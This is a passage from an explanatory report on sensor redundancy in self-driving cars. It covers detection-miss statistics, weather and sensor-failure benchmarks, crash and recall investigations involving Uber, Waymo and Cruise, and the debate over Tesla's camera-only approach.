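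Some of that gain comes from objects the lidar detector missed. *FOMO-3D* shows a scene in which a lidar-only network missed an adult and a construction worker and reported a bicycle that wasn't there. With camera data, the system found both people and no longer reported the bicycle. In another scene, it reported the same construction workers several times because the image detector had produced duplicates that later stages failed to remove.

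To find out how many misses a second sensor removes, one has to count objects instead of comparing scores. Cao and colleagues' records of separate camera and lidar detectors make this possible. They give the following misses per 100 real objects of each type:

| Object | Camera alone | Lidar alone | Both miss | Lidar misses that the camera removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 43 | 28 | 23 | 5 |
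| Truck | 51 | 29 | 26 | 3 |
| Pedestrian | 58 | 51 | 37 | 14 |
| Bicycle | 65 | 60 | 46 | 14 |
| Traffic cone | 53 | 56 | 39 | 17 |
| All objects | 54 | 40 | 31 | 9 |

The camera helps most with the objects that return the fewest lidar points, such as pedestrians and cyclists. These road users are also hurt most in a collision, so the modest overall gain of 9 objects in 100 understates the safety benefit.

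These counts look worse than the same detectors' official scores partly because about a third of the objects lie outside the range nuScenes evaluates. Cao and colleagues also used a single confidence threshold. For their count with both sensors, they assumed that the car accepts a detection from either one, and they left out the extra false alarms this rule causes.

The gain from a second detector depends on how good that detector is, even on a car that relies mainly on lidar. Cao and colleagues paired the same lidar detector with different camera detectors. The best of three camera detectors removed 14 lidar misses per 100 pedestrians, while the weakest removed only 6.

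*Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compared detected and missed pedestrians and found that lidar detectors detected moving pedestrians more readily than people who were standing, sitting or lying down. For camera detectors, distance was the greater problem. A camera could therefore plausibly make up for a lidar miss when a person is lying in the road nearby, although it would have to recognise someone in an unusual posture.

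### One frame or several

The nuScenes team tested how much earlier frames help by giving the same lidar detector one, five or ten successive scans. Before combining the scans, they shifted the older ones to account for the car's movement and labelled each point with its age. A pedestrian who returns two points per scan has about twenty after ten scans, and the spread of those points shows which way she is walking.

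| Lidar scans | Time covered | mAP | NDS | Average speed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One scan | 21.9 | 31.8 | 1.21 m/s |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 27.7 | 42.9 | 0.34 m/s |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 28.8 | 44.8 | 0.30 m/s |

Using ten scans raised mAP by nearly a third, and five scans were enough for most of that gain. More than half of the 13-point gain in NDS came from better speed estimates, which help the planner but don't increase the number of objects detected. The detector dates from 2019 and scores far below current ones, so the gain on a modern network could be quite different.

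Current camera detectors also use earlier frames. The weakest of the three camera detectors in Cao and colleagues' comparison, with an mAP of 29.8, processes single images, while the best, at 55.0, carries a memory of each object from frame to frame. The two also differ in almost everything else, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the memory.

The gain in the lidar test comes from extra information and involves little redundancy, because all ten scans come from one sensor. If that sensor stops, the car has at most half a second of old points left. At 20 metres per second, it travels 10 metres in that time.

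nuScenes is also badly suited to showing whether memory prevents long gaps, because it has labels for only two frames a second. The 1.4 seconds of misses that caused a crash in the stopped-car example would span two or three labelled frames. In a frame-by-frame score, they would count the same as three harmless misses scattered over a whole drive. The Waymo data has labels ten times a second, which is enough to reveal such runs.

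### Fog, rain, snow and darkness

nuScenes contains real rain and real darkness, but for fog and snow researchers usually alter recordings made in better weather. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, did this at five levels of severity. Their simulated fog blurs the images and removes more lidar points the further away they are. Rain removes points at random and displaces others, and snow also adds false ones. Night darkens the images and leaves the lidar data alone. The table gives the mAP at the most severe level, except for snow, where that level left almost nothing to compare:

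| Condition | Camera only | Lidar only | Both (BEVFusion) | Lead of both over lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 34.3 | 56.3 | 66.9 | +10.6 |
| Fog | 17.1 | 34.7 | 50.0 | +15.3 |
| Night | 2.0 | 56.3 | 62.1 | +5.8 |
| Low sun | 18.7 | 54.3 | 56.3 | +2.0 |
| Rain | 14.9 | 36.7 | 37.4 | +0.7 |
| Snow, level 4 of 5 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 7.0 | −4.9 |

Adding the camera helped more in fog than in clear weather, probably because it still showed distant objects that no longer returned lidar points. In heavy rain it added almost nothing. In heavy snow the fused network did worse than lidar alone, so the ruined images seem to have harmed detection. The comparison between the fused and lidar-only networks is reasonably fair, because BEVFusion with its cameras switched off scores 56.2, almost the same as the lidar-only detector.

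Detection accuracy in simulated weather depends heavily on severity, so a claim that a detector is "robust to snow" means little without the severity level. For BEVFusion in snow, *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reported an mAP of 62.8. Using the same family of simulated conditions, Zhang and colleagues reported results ranging from 59.4 in the lightest snow to 0.5 in the heaviest.

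Park and colleagues also compiled results for the real rain and night scenes in nuScenes. In rain, TransFusion scored 64.0 with lidar alone and 67.5 with cameras added. These are close to its scores on the whole dataset, which suggests that the rain was mostly light. At night, it scored 37.5 with lidar alone and 39.8 with cameras added.

Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness can't explain why the lidar-only score was so much lower at night. The sample is a more likely cause. Only about 12% of the labelled frames come from night drives, and any class that is rare in them can lower the average. A camera-only detector in the same comparison scored 44.0 in rain and 21.2 at night, a drop of 52%, while the lidar-only score dropped 41%. The difference between those two drops is a better guide to the effect of darkness than either score.

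None of these comparisons includes radar, the sensor that fog and darkness affect least, so they can't show how much adding it would reduce missed detections. Measurements of that benefit are hard to find. When the nuScenes team tried their lidar detector on radar data in 2019, the results weren't promising, partly because radar returns so few points, at most ten for an object 50 metres away. A test could measure the benefit by running the same camera-lidar system in real fog with and without radar and counting the objects missed.

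### When a sensor stops working

The results so far show what a second sensor adds while both work, but redundancy also means that the car can still detect objects when one fails. For Cao and colleagues' separate detectors, the effect of a failure follows from the counts. With both sensors working, the car misses 31 objects in 100. It misses 40 if the camera fails and 54 if the lidar fails.

Fused networks can behave very differently. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) introduced a set of sensor-loss tests for nuScenes, which both Park and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues have since used. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the mAPs were:

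| Fused detector | Both sensors | Lidar lost | All cameras lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion, trained with sensors removed at random | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| BEVFusion with a protected camera path | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| CMT | 69.7 | 37.8 | 61.0 |
| MoME | 70.3 | 40.6 | 61.4 |
| MEFormer | 70.5 | 41.0 | 62.1 |

Zhang and colleagues' camera-only detector scored 32.6. Ordinary BEVFusion scores more than twice that while both sensors work, but zero once the lidar fails, even though all six cameras still work. Fusion therefore improved detection but provided no redundancy against a lidar failure, and a car with no lidar would be better off in that situation.

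Losing the cameras does less damage, but a fused network without them can still perform worse than one designed to use only lidar. In Cao and colleagues' tests, TransFusion scored 61.1 without its cameras, about 4 points below its lidar-only version.

Removing sensors at random during training is the usual remedy, and the second row shows that it can go wrong. It recovered some ability to work without lidar but cost BEVFusion 11 points when everything worked, and it even lowered the score without cameras. Zhang and colleagues got much better results by training in stages:

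1. They trained a camera path without any lidar data.
2. They froze the camera and lidar networks and trained only the parts that combine them, blanking the lidar in a quarter of the examples and the cameras in another quarter.
3. They then trained the whole network gently with the same mixture.

Without lidar, the resulting network scored 32.8, almost the same as the camera-only detector, so it could still fall back on the cameras. The change increased its size by only 3%. The three designs at the bottom of the table score higher without lidar but are about twice as large. All of these designs score far below the best camera-only detector in Cao and colleagues' tests, which reached 55.0, so a developer who expects lidar failures could benefit from also running a dedicated camera detector.

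A spare path also needs a sound rule for when to use it. MoME, the design by Park and colleagues, has three output stages of the kind described earlier, for cameras, lidar and both. An early version ran all three at once and kept the result with the highest confidence. With both sensors working, mAP fell from 70.3 to 33.4. Because the stages had learned their confidence scores separately, a bad box from one could outrank a good box from another. Park and colleagues then trained a router to choose a stage for each possible object. When the lidar failed, the router sent 92% of possible objects to the camera stage. With both sensors working, mAP rose to 71.2.

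Sensors often fail only partially. When Zhang and colleagues limited the lidar's view to the 120 degrees ahead, BEVFusion's mAP dropped to 20.2. A network that worked normally in those 120 degrees and found nothing elsewhere would score about 22, so the cameras apparently contributed almost nothing in the other 240 degrees, which they still covered. MoME scored 48.6 in the same test.

A muddy camera, unlike a dead one, still delivers an image. When Park and colleagues laid images of mud over the camera pictures, a camera-only detector's score fell from 34.9 to 14.3, BEVFusion's from 68.5 to 64.8 and MoME's from 71.2 to 65.6. MoME had trained only with sensors that were completely missing, and its router still sent 81% of the possible objects to the stage that uses both sensors. It lost more points than BEVFusion, which had no special training, so training with missing sensors evidently doesn't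 fully prepare a network for mud on the camera.

Misaligned sensors lower the score even when they all keep running, as in the BEVDilation tests described earlier. Zhang and colleagues tested protected camera paths by rotating the sensors up to 5 degrees relative to each other and delaying one by up to three frames. The version with the protected camera path scored higher than ordinary BEVFusion throughout, though both got worse.

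Scores from such tests may not be comparable across papers. Two teams tested BEVFusion with lidar points inside the labelled boxes disappearing with a probability of 50%. Zhang and colleagues reported a score of 34.3, while Park and colleagues reported 63.2. One possible explanation is that the first test removed all the points from half of the objects, while the second removed half of the points from every object. If so, the first score, which is about half of BEVFusion's normal score, suggests that the cameras detected hardly any of the objects that the lidar lost.

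### Weighting misses by danger

Missing an object 5 metres ahead matters more than missing one 50 metres away, but neither mAP nor NDS accounts for an object's distance, as *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) points out. The paper tests a simple correction that weights each object by one over its distance.

Weighting misses by distance considerably changes how useful a second sensor appears. Cao and colleagues give miss rates for four distance bands, and for simplicity we can suppose that each band contains the same number of objects. Without weights, adding the camera cuts lidar misses from 37.9 to 29.6 per 100, or by 22%. If we weight the bands by typical distances of 5, 20, 40 and 60 metres, the miss rate falls from 23.2 to 13.3, or by 43%. The weighted reduction is larger because the camera recovers most of the lidar's misses close to the car.

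Distance is only a rough measure of danger, since a parked car 5 metres to the side may matter less than a stopped one 40 metres ahead. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) instead weights each object by how critical it is to the car's safety, and uses these weights to evaluate nine detectors on nuScenes. The braking-based metrics described earlier similarly measure how hard the car would have to brake after a miss. *Planner-centric* metrics run the planner once with the detected objects and once with the true ones, and count an error only if it changes the plan. The result then depends on the planner, and a miss can go unnoticed if the car was already slowing for another reason.

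The main test of any such metric is whether it predicts collisions. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* checks this by connecting different detectors to a driving system in a simulator, recording the collisions and an overall driving score, and comparing these with each detector's benchmark results. *Diffusion-Based Particle-DETR for BEV Perception* (2023) cites a claim that NDS reflects real driving better than mAP does. That is plausible, because a planner can also cause a crash when the detector finds a car but gets its speed wrong. However, NDS is less useful for estimating missed objects because it can rise mainly from better speed estimates, as the test with ten lidar scans showed.

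### The joint misses nobody has published

Most of these results rest on the nuScenes validation set, which contains 150 scenes of 20 seconds, or 50 minutes of driving. Even if two channels never missed the same object in that time, engineers could be 95% confident only that joint misses happen less than about 3.6 times an hour. Benchmarks can compare designs on common misses, but they are far too small to measure the rare ones that Mobileye's argument depends on.

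They also cover some causes of failure much better than others. Possenti and colleagues note that public datasets on difficult conditions mostly cover weather, and that hardware, calibration and software faults are badly underrepresented. The sensor-loss tests fill part of this gap with artificial faults, which show what happens after a fault but not how often faults occur.

Two separate channels rarely miss the same object at once, so only companies with large fleets drive enough to measure how often it happens, and none has published a rate. A useful report would include the number of these joint misses per million kilometres for objects in the car's path, how long each lasted, and how far away the object was. Hoss and colleagues found in 2021 that the field had no common method for testing perception on real roads, so companies would also have to agree on what counts as a miss.

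Part of the figure would be fairly easy to obtain. A car usually detects an object as it gets closer. Software can then check the recording for when each channel first reported that object, which reveals any earlier period when both missed it. Finding objects that neither channel ever detected would still require another source, such as human labels or a sensor that the car's own software doesn't use.

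## Crashes and recalls in which redundant perception failed

There is no published rate for how often different sensors miss the same object at the same time, so most public evidence about redundancy in real traffic comes from crash investigations and recalls. Cars with lidar, radar and cameras have hit a pedestrian, a bus, a utility pole and gates. In several cases, the car had detected the object before hitting it.

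### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo, had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and was driving a route Uber had mapped in detail. Its sensors had been recalibrated on schedule five days earlier, and the system reported no sensor failure during the trip.

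The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the lidar 0.4 seconds later. The software then kept changing its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Unknown object (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
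| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

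The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it usually treated the woman as a new object that wasn't moving. When the class briefly stayed the same, it predicted that she would move along the left lane like ordinary traffic. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber's design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

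She covered roughly nine metres in those 5.6 seconds at a steady walking pace. A tracker that kept her earlier positions and assumed a constant speed would probably have predicted that she would enter the car's lane. The car would have had time to act on that prediction, since going by the recorded speeds it was still about 48 metres away with 2.5 seconds left, and braking within the software's own limits would have taken about 42 metres.

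Uber's software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the pause began.

The car was about 22 metres from her when the pause started, and it travelled about 19 metres during that second. The police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which gives a stopping distance of 21 metres. Even if the brakes had taken a fifth of a second to respond, full braking from the start of the pause would have cut the impact speed to about 14 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. After the pause, the software planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake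 hard just to make a collision less severe.

Another sensor would have made little difference, because the existing ones did detect the woman. She becomes visible in the recording from the system's forward camera only about 2 seconds before impact, more than 3 seconds after the radar and lidar had detected her.

The car had a separate Volvo emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and might have saved her. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. The NTSB found that switching off Volvo's system without fully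 replacing it had removed a layer of redundancy.

The remaining safeguard was the operator, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Uber had earlier cut the crew from two operators to one. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and this operator 73 times, which may have made it harder for her to stay alert.

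After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's motion history when the object is reclassified, and to brake as hard as the system's limits allow even when braking can't prevent a collision. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring the operators' attention in real time.

### Two collisions with the same towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along the shared turn lane in the middle of a road. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to the right. A Waymo robotaxi approaching from behind hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup.

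Both collisions happened at low relative speed, according to Waymo's safety defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Neither car was carrying passengers, and nobody was hurt. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo explained that its software predicted the pickup's motion wrongly because of the mismatch between the two vehicles' directions. Neither document mentions a missed detection, so another sensor would probably not have helped. A simple prediction from the pickup's recent positions might have worked better, because the pickup kept moving along the road at the same angle.

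The second collision shows how a flaw repeats across a fleet. Both Waymos ran the same software, so the second car made the same mistake in the same unusual situation. A second copy of that software inside each car wouldn't have prevented either collision.

The recall covered 444 driving systems. Waymo had finished updating them a month before it filed the report, which is common for robotaxis because the company owns the whole fleet.

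### A bus whose front half was out of sight

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The car had detected both of the bus's jointed sections as it pulled out of a stop ahead, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the car's lane. The bus then slowed down. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it. The car braked too late. Claims Journal (2023) reported moderate damage to the car and no injuries.

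The software's memory of an object contributed to this crash. Keeping the front section of the bus in memory was sensible, since it was still there. But the two sections of the bus were joined, so when the visible one slowed down, the software should have calculated that the hidden one was slowing too. Instead, it used its estimate of the hidden section's motion to predict the motion of the visible one.

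The rear of the bus was directly ahead of the car, so another sensor would have helped only if the software had given its measurements more weight than the prediction. A separate safety layer that reacted to the nearest solid surface, without predicting how a bus moves, might have braked in time. Cruise had introduced the faulty code ten weeks before the crash and replaced it on all 300 affected systems two days after.

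A second recall that year covered 950 Cruise systems and involved their collision-detection software, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). NHTSA had been investigating whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume*, the agency closed that investigation after Cruise filed the recall, which concerned what the cars did after a collision.

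### A utility pole with two failed safeguards

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. It was on its way to pick up a passenger and was moving at about 8 mph, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo issues another recall after driverless taxi crash* (2024). The pole stood at street level behind yellow lines, with no kerb.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision to happen:

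1. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

The report doesn't define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm hitting the object would do. The system could only have scored the pole if it had detected it. The car had two safeguards, the score and the map, and both were wrong about the pole.

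The map may have hidden the software's error in scoring poles. Most poles stand behind a kerb, which the map records as a hard edge, so the car stays away from them whatever their score. The software could therefore have scored poles too low for a long time without the car hitting one. Like an unnoticed sensor fault, the error would have shown up only when the map failed too.

More lidar or camera data would have helped only if it had raised the score. A simple check for any solid object in the planned path, without classifying it, would probably have stopped the car. Waymo corrected both safeguards on all 672 affected systems by changing how the software responds to poles and adding hard edges near them to the map.

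### Recalls and investigations in 2025 and 2026

In some later cases, the sensors or detectors may have been at fault. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had asked about seven, and Waymo reported nine more. The collisions happened between December 2022 and December 2024, and none caused an injury. The report attributes them to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the car responded, but does not give the number for each cause.

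A chain across a driveway is hard for both main sensors to detect. It covers only a thin line of pixels in a camera image, and most lidar pulses pass above or below it. A lidar or camera with finer resolution might have helped in some of these cases. Waymo said that a software update had made such collisions much less likely, so better use of the existing sensors evidently helped too.

The problem of cars entering closed motorway lanes has been harder to fix. Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

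The different sensors provided less redundancy here than one might expect. Lidar and radar can't read a sign that the camera software misses, and in tests on nuScenes, the camera and lidar detectors often both missed cones, among other objects. A fixed map makes matters worse because it still shows the closed lane as open. Current information about planned roadworks would have helped in Phoenix. Waymo's remedy included a better way to identify such zones in advance, and software updates to recognise them more reliably and slow down when the car might be in one.

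Waymo began returning to motorways on 25 June. Its cars then had eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None caused a collision or injury. California banned Waymo from the state's motorways, and the company then stopped using motorways nationwide. It filed another recall covering 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November it was still working on a lasting fix. As in the towed-truck case, identical cars made the same mistake one after another, but here seven did so on a single day.

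In two other recalls, Waymo's own account says that the car had detected the danger or that its sensors were working:

- **Flooded roads.** On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected possibly impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit. It slowed down but drove on, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The incident happened in San Antonio, the Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reported. As a temporary measure, Waymo used weather limits and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding.
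- **School buses.** Cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights sometimes set off again too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a change in how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software wrongly concluded that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and should move out of the way. Waymo says the sensors remained fully functional.

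An extra sensor would not have corrected either decision. The school-bus fix may also have been incomplete. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether it worked, because most of the known violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

The same article describes a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's directions at first, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A second sensor on the same roof would probably have been blocked too. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. If that is correct, the car needed to keep following the last signal until it detected a new one. It apparently stopped acting on its memory too soon, whereas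 the Cruise car had relied too heavily on its memory of a hidden object.

NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

### The pattern, and the crashes that never happened

In six of these cases (the Tempe pedestrian, the bus, the towed pickup, the pole, the flood and the school buses), the official account places the main failure after detection. In the first three, the software gave more weight to its expectations about a type of object than to evidence of how that object was moving. A car may have three kinds of sensor but only one program that predicts what other road users will do, and an error in that program affects its predictions whichever sensors detect the object.

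Apart from the Tempe investigation, most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. The recall form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo and Cruise gave no explanation there in any of the full reports on these cases. Their descriptions of the defect usually name the stage that failed but include no sensor data that outsiders could check. The number of recalls also doesn't measure how safe the cars are, because a larger fleet will encounter more unusual situations. Waymo's recalls covered 444 systems in early 2024 and 4,488 vehicles in November 2026.

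Crash records also omit the cases in which redundancy worked. When a camera misses a pedestrian but the lidar detects her, the car brakes and nobody files a crash report. Suppose a fleet's lidar misses 1,000 objects in the cars' paths and the cameras catch 990 of them. The software also mispredicts the motion of 30 objects that the sensors detected. If every uncorrected error leads to a crash, there are 40 crashes, 30 of them from bad predictions. An investigator who looked only at those crashes might conclude that extra sensors hardly matter, even though the cameras prevented 990 others.

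Overall crash rates can't separate these effects. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers reports, but that figure reflects everything about the cars, including how cautiously they drive. A company could measure how much the second sensor contributes by replaying recorded drives in simulation with one sensor's data removed and counting the additional collisions. That would also allow a fairer comparison with cars that rely on cameras alone, such as the Teslas that NHTSA has investigated over crashes in poor visibility.

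## Are cameras alone enough?

Tesla's cars once had radar as well as eight cameras. In May 2021 the company began delivering North American Model 3 and Model Y cars without radar. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had called radar one of the last "crutches" Tesla wanted to give up on the way to full autonomy, Claims Journal reported. Tesla dropped radar from the Model S and X in February 2022, according to Motor Authority. Its robotaxis also rely on cameras alone, while Waymo's use cameras, lidar and radar.

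### The case for cameras

People drive mostly by sight, so images must contain nearly all the information that driving requires. Supporters of the camera-only approach conclude that a good enough network could also drive from images, without getting tired or distracted. This is a good argument that cameras can be enough in principle, but it doesn't show that today's networks interpret images well enough. People also crash in fog and low sun, where other sensors would help most.

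A camera-only car also has some redundancy. Where cameras overlap, one can detect an object that another misses, and a tracker can keep estimating an object's position through a second of glare. But neither helps much when fog or dust affects every camera for longer.

Cost matters too. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reported that Musk has long criticised lidar as too expensive. Americans take more than 3.6 billion ride-hailing trips a year, and Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* estimates that serving that market would take millions of vehicles. If Tesla's approach works, each Cybercab will cost a fraction as much to build as a Waymo.

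Cheaper cars could prevent more crashes overall. Suppose one design avoids 90% of the crashes that human drivers would have had, but is so expensive that it does only 1% of all driving. A cheaper design avoids 60% and does 5% of the driving. The first prevents 0.9% of all crashes and the second 3%. This works only if the cheaper cars are safer than human drivers.

More cars also produce more data. Tesla removed radar from its best-selling models first to quickly study a large amount of real driving, according to a company statement in GearBrain's *Why Tesla is now shipping cars without radar sensors for Autopilot*. Tesla has also posted that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, a claim that NHTSA quotes in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). That is about 206 million miles a day, roughly as many as Waymo's cars have ever driven without a human driver, though people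 drive many of Tesla's miles. This data includes many rare events, such as overturned lorries, that a network can learn to recognise. The data is less useful when dust blocks the light, and it doesn't directly reveal what the cameras missed unless a driver brakes or takes over.

Finally, a camera-only car can compensate for poor visibility by slowing down, as careful drivers do. Suppose fog limits detection to 40 metres, the car takes half a second to react, and it brakes at 6 m/s². It can drive at up to 69 km/h and still stop for a stationary object, according to the stopping formula in *Perception Simplex*. A longer-range radar would let the car go faster, but it could be safe without one.

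However, the car has to estimate correctly how far it can see. If its software still uses a range of 100 metres, the formula allows 114 km/h. At that speed, a car that detects an object 40 metres away would hit it at about 97 km/h. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether cameras and their software can detect when their view has deteriorated.

### Waymo's case

Waymo argues that different kinds of sensor fail under different conditions, and after more than 200 million driverless miles it calls a combination of them "indispensable". That mileage shows that cars with cameras, lidar and radar can drive without a human on a large scale, but not whether cars with only cameras could do the same, because Waymo's driverless fleet has always had the other sensors.

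Removing sensors is a more direct test. Axios reported that Waymo did this when training its models and found that visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them missing. Neither Axios nor Waymo's own article gives figures.

If Waymo tested cameras alone by switching off the lidar in a system built around it, the result would exaggerate what a camera-only car lacks. On nuScenes, BEVFusion scored zero without its lidar, while a network designed for cameras alone scored 55.0. It would be fairer to train the best possible camera-only system, then count the objects that it and the lidar-equipped system each miss in fog, glare and darkness.

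Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that better AI can't make up for missing information: "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much". This is clearly true of a pedestrian completely hidden by glare, but less clearly true of a faint shape that current networks overlook, since a better network might find it in the same image. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo wants would favour Waymo, and that rapid advances in AI could still open a faster route to self-driving.

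### When sensors disagree

Musk argues that lidar and radar make a car less safe because they can disagree with the cameras. In a 2025 post that Electrek (2025) reproduced, he asked "which one wins?" and said that this ambiguity increases risk. He added that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety.

The camera and lidar from the earlier Bayes example can test this. They detect 80% and 95% of objects, raise false alarms on 2% and 1% of empty patches of road, and err independently. Suppose there are 10,000 patches, 100 of which contain an object, and that a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm:

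| Rule for reporting an object | Objects missed | False alarms | Total harm (99 × misses + false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 20 | 198 | 2,178 |
| Camera and lidar must both detect it | 24 | 2 | 2,378 |
| Lidar wins every disagreement | 5 | 99 | 594 |
| Either detection is enough | 1 | 295 | 394 |

Adding lidar makes this car worse if the software discards every object that only one sensor detects. With a better rule, the same lidar cuts the total harm by more than 80%. The sensors disagree equally often in both cases, so the difference in harm comes from how the software resolves the disagreements.

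If a designer knows how reliable each sensor is, the best rule for combining a camera with a second sensor must do at least as well as the camera alone, because the designer could always choose to ignore the second sensor.

Musk has a point, because real software often falls short of the best rule. An early version of MoME lost more than half its score because it used whichever output stage had the highest confidence. In simulated heavy snow, BEVFusion did worse than a lidar-only network. Every extra sensor also needs calibration, computing power and testing, and a company might improve safety more by putting that effort elsewhere.

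His argument is most convincing for a poor sensor. An old radar might return a strong stationary echo from 90% of stopped cars, but also from 30% of empty patches because of bridges and signs, so its likelihood ratio is only 3. If the camera has found nothing, the echo raises the probability of a stopped car from 0.2% to 0.6%. Braking for every such echo would be intolerable, so the radar is almost no help in detecting stopped cars, though it may still measure the speed of moving vehicles very well.

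According to the enthusiast site TeslaMagz, Musk has said that Tesla developed a high-resolution radar for some Model S and X cars but turned it off because it couldn't compare with cameras. Even a sensor that is worse than a camera overall can detect some of what the camera misses. In the nuScenes data, the lidar detector missed 51 of every 100 pedestrians, and the weaker camera detector found 14 of those 51.

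Musk has reportedly conceded something similar, writing in a private message that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but maintaining that no satisfactory radar was available. 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese article based on Electrek's reporting, describes the message second-hand.

Even without radar, the software has to resolve conflicts. Two cameras with overlapping views can disagree, and a new image can contradict a track built from earlier ones. If Tesla's cars get redundancy from overlap and memory, their software already has to decide which evidence to trust.

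In the same post, Musk claimed that Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways because of sensor conflicts. Electrek called the highway claim false, because Waymo was already testing driverless cars on freeways with employees. Waymo did stop using freeways in November 2026, but because of the incidents in closed lanes.

### What happened after Tesla removed radar

Complaints about needless braking rose after Tesla removed radar, whereas one would expect them to fall if conflicts between radar and cameras had been a major cause. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months, according to its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022).

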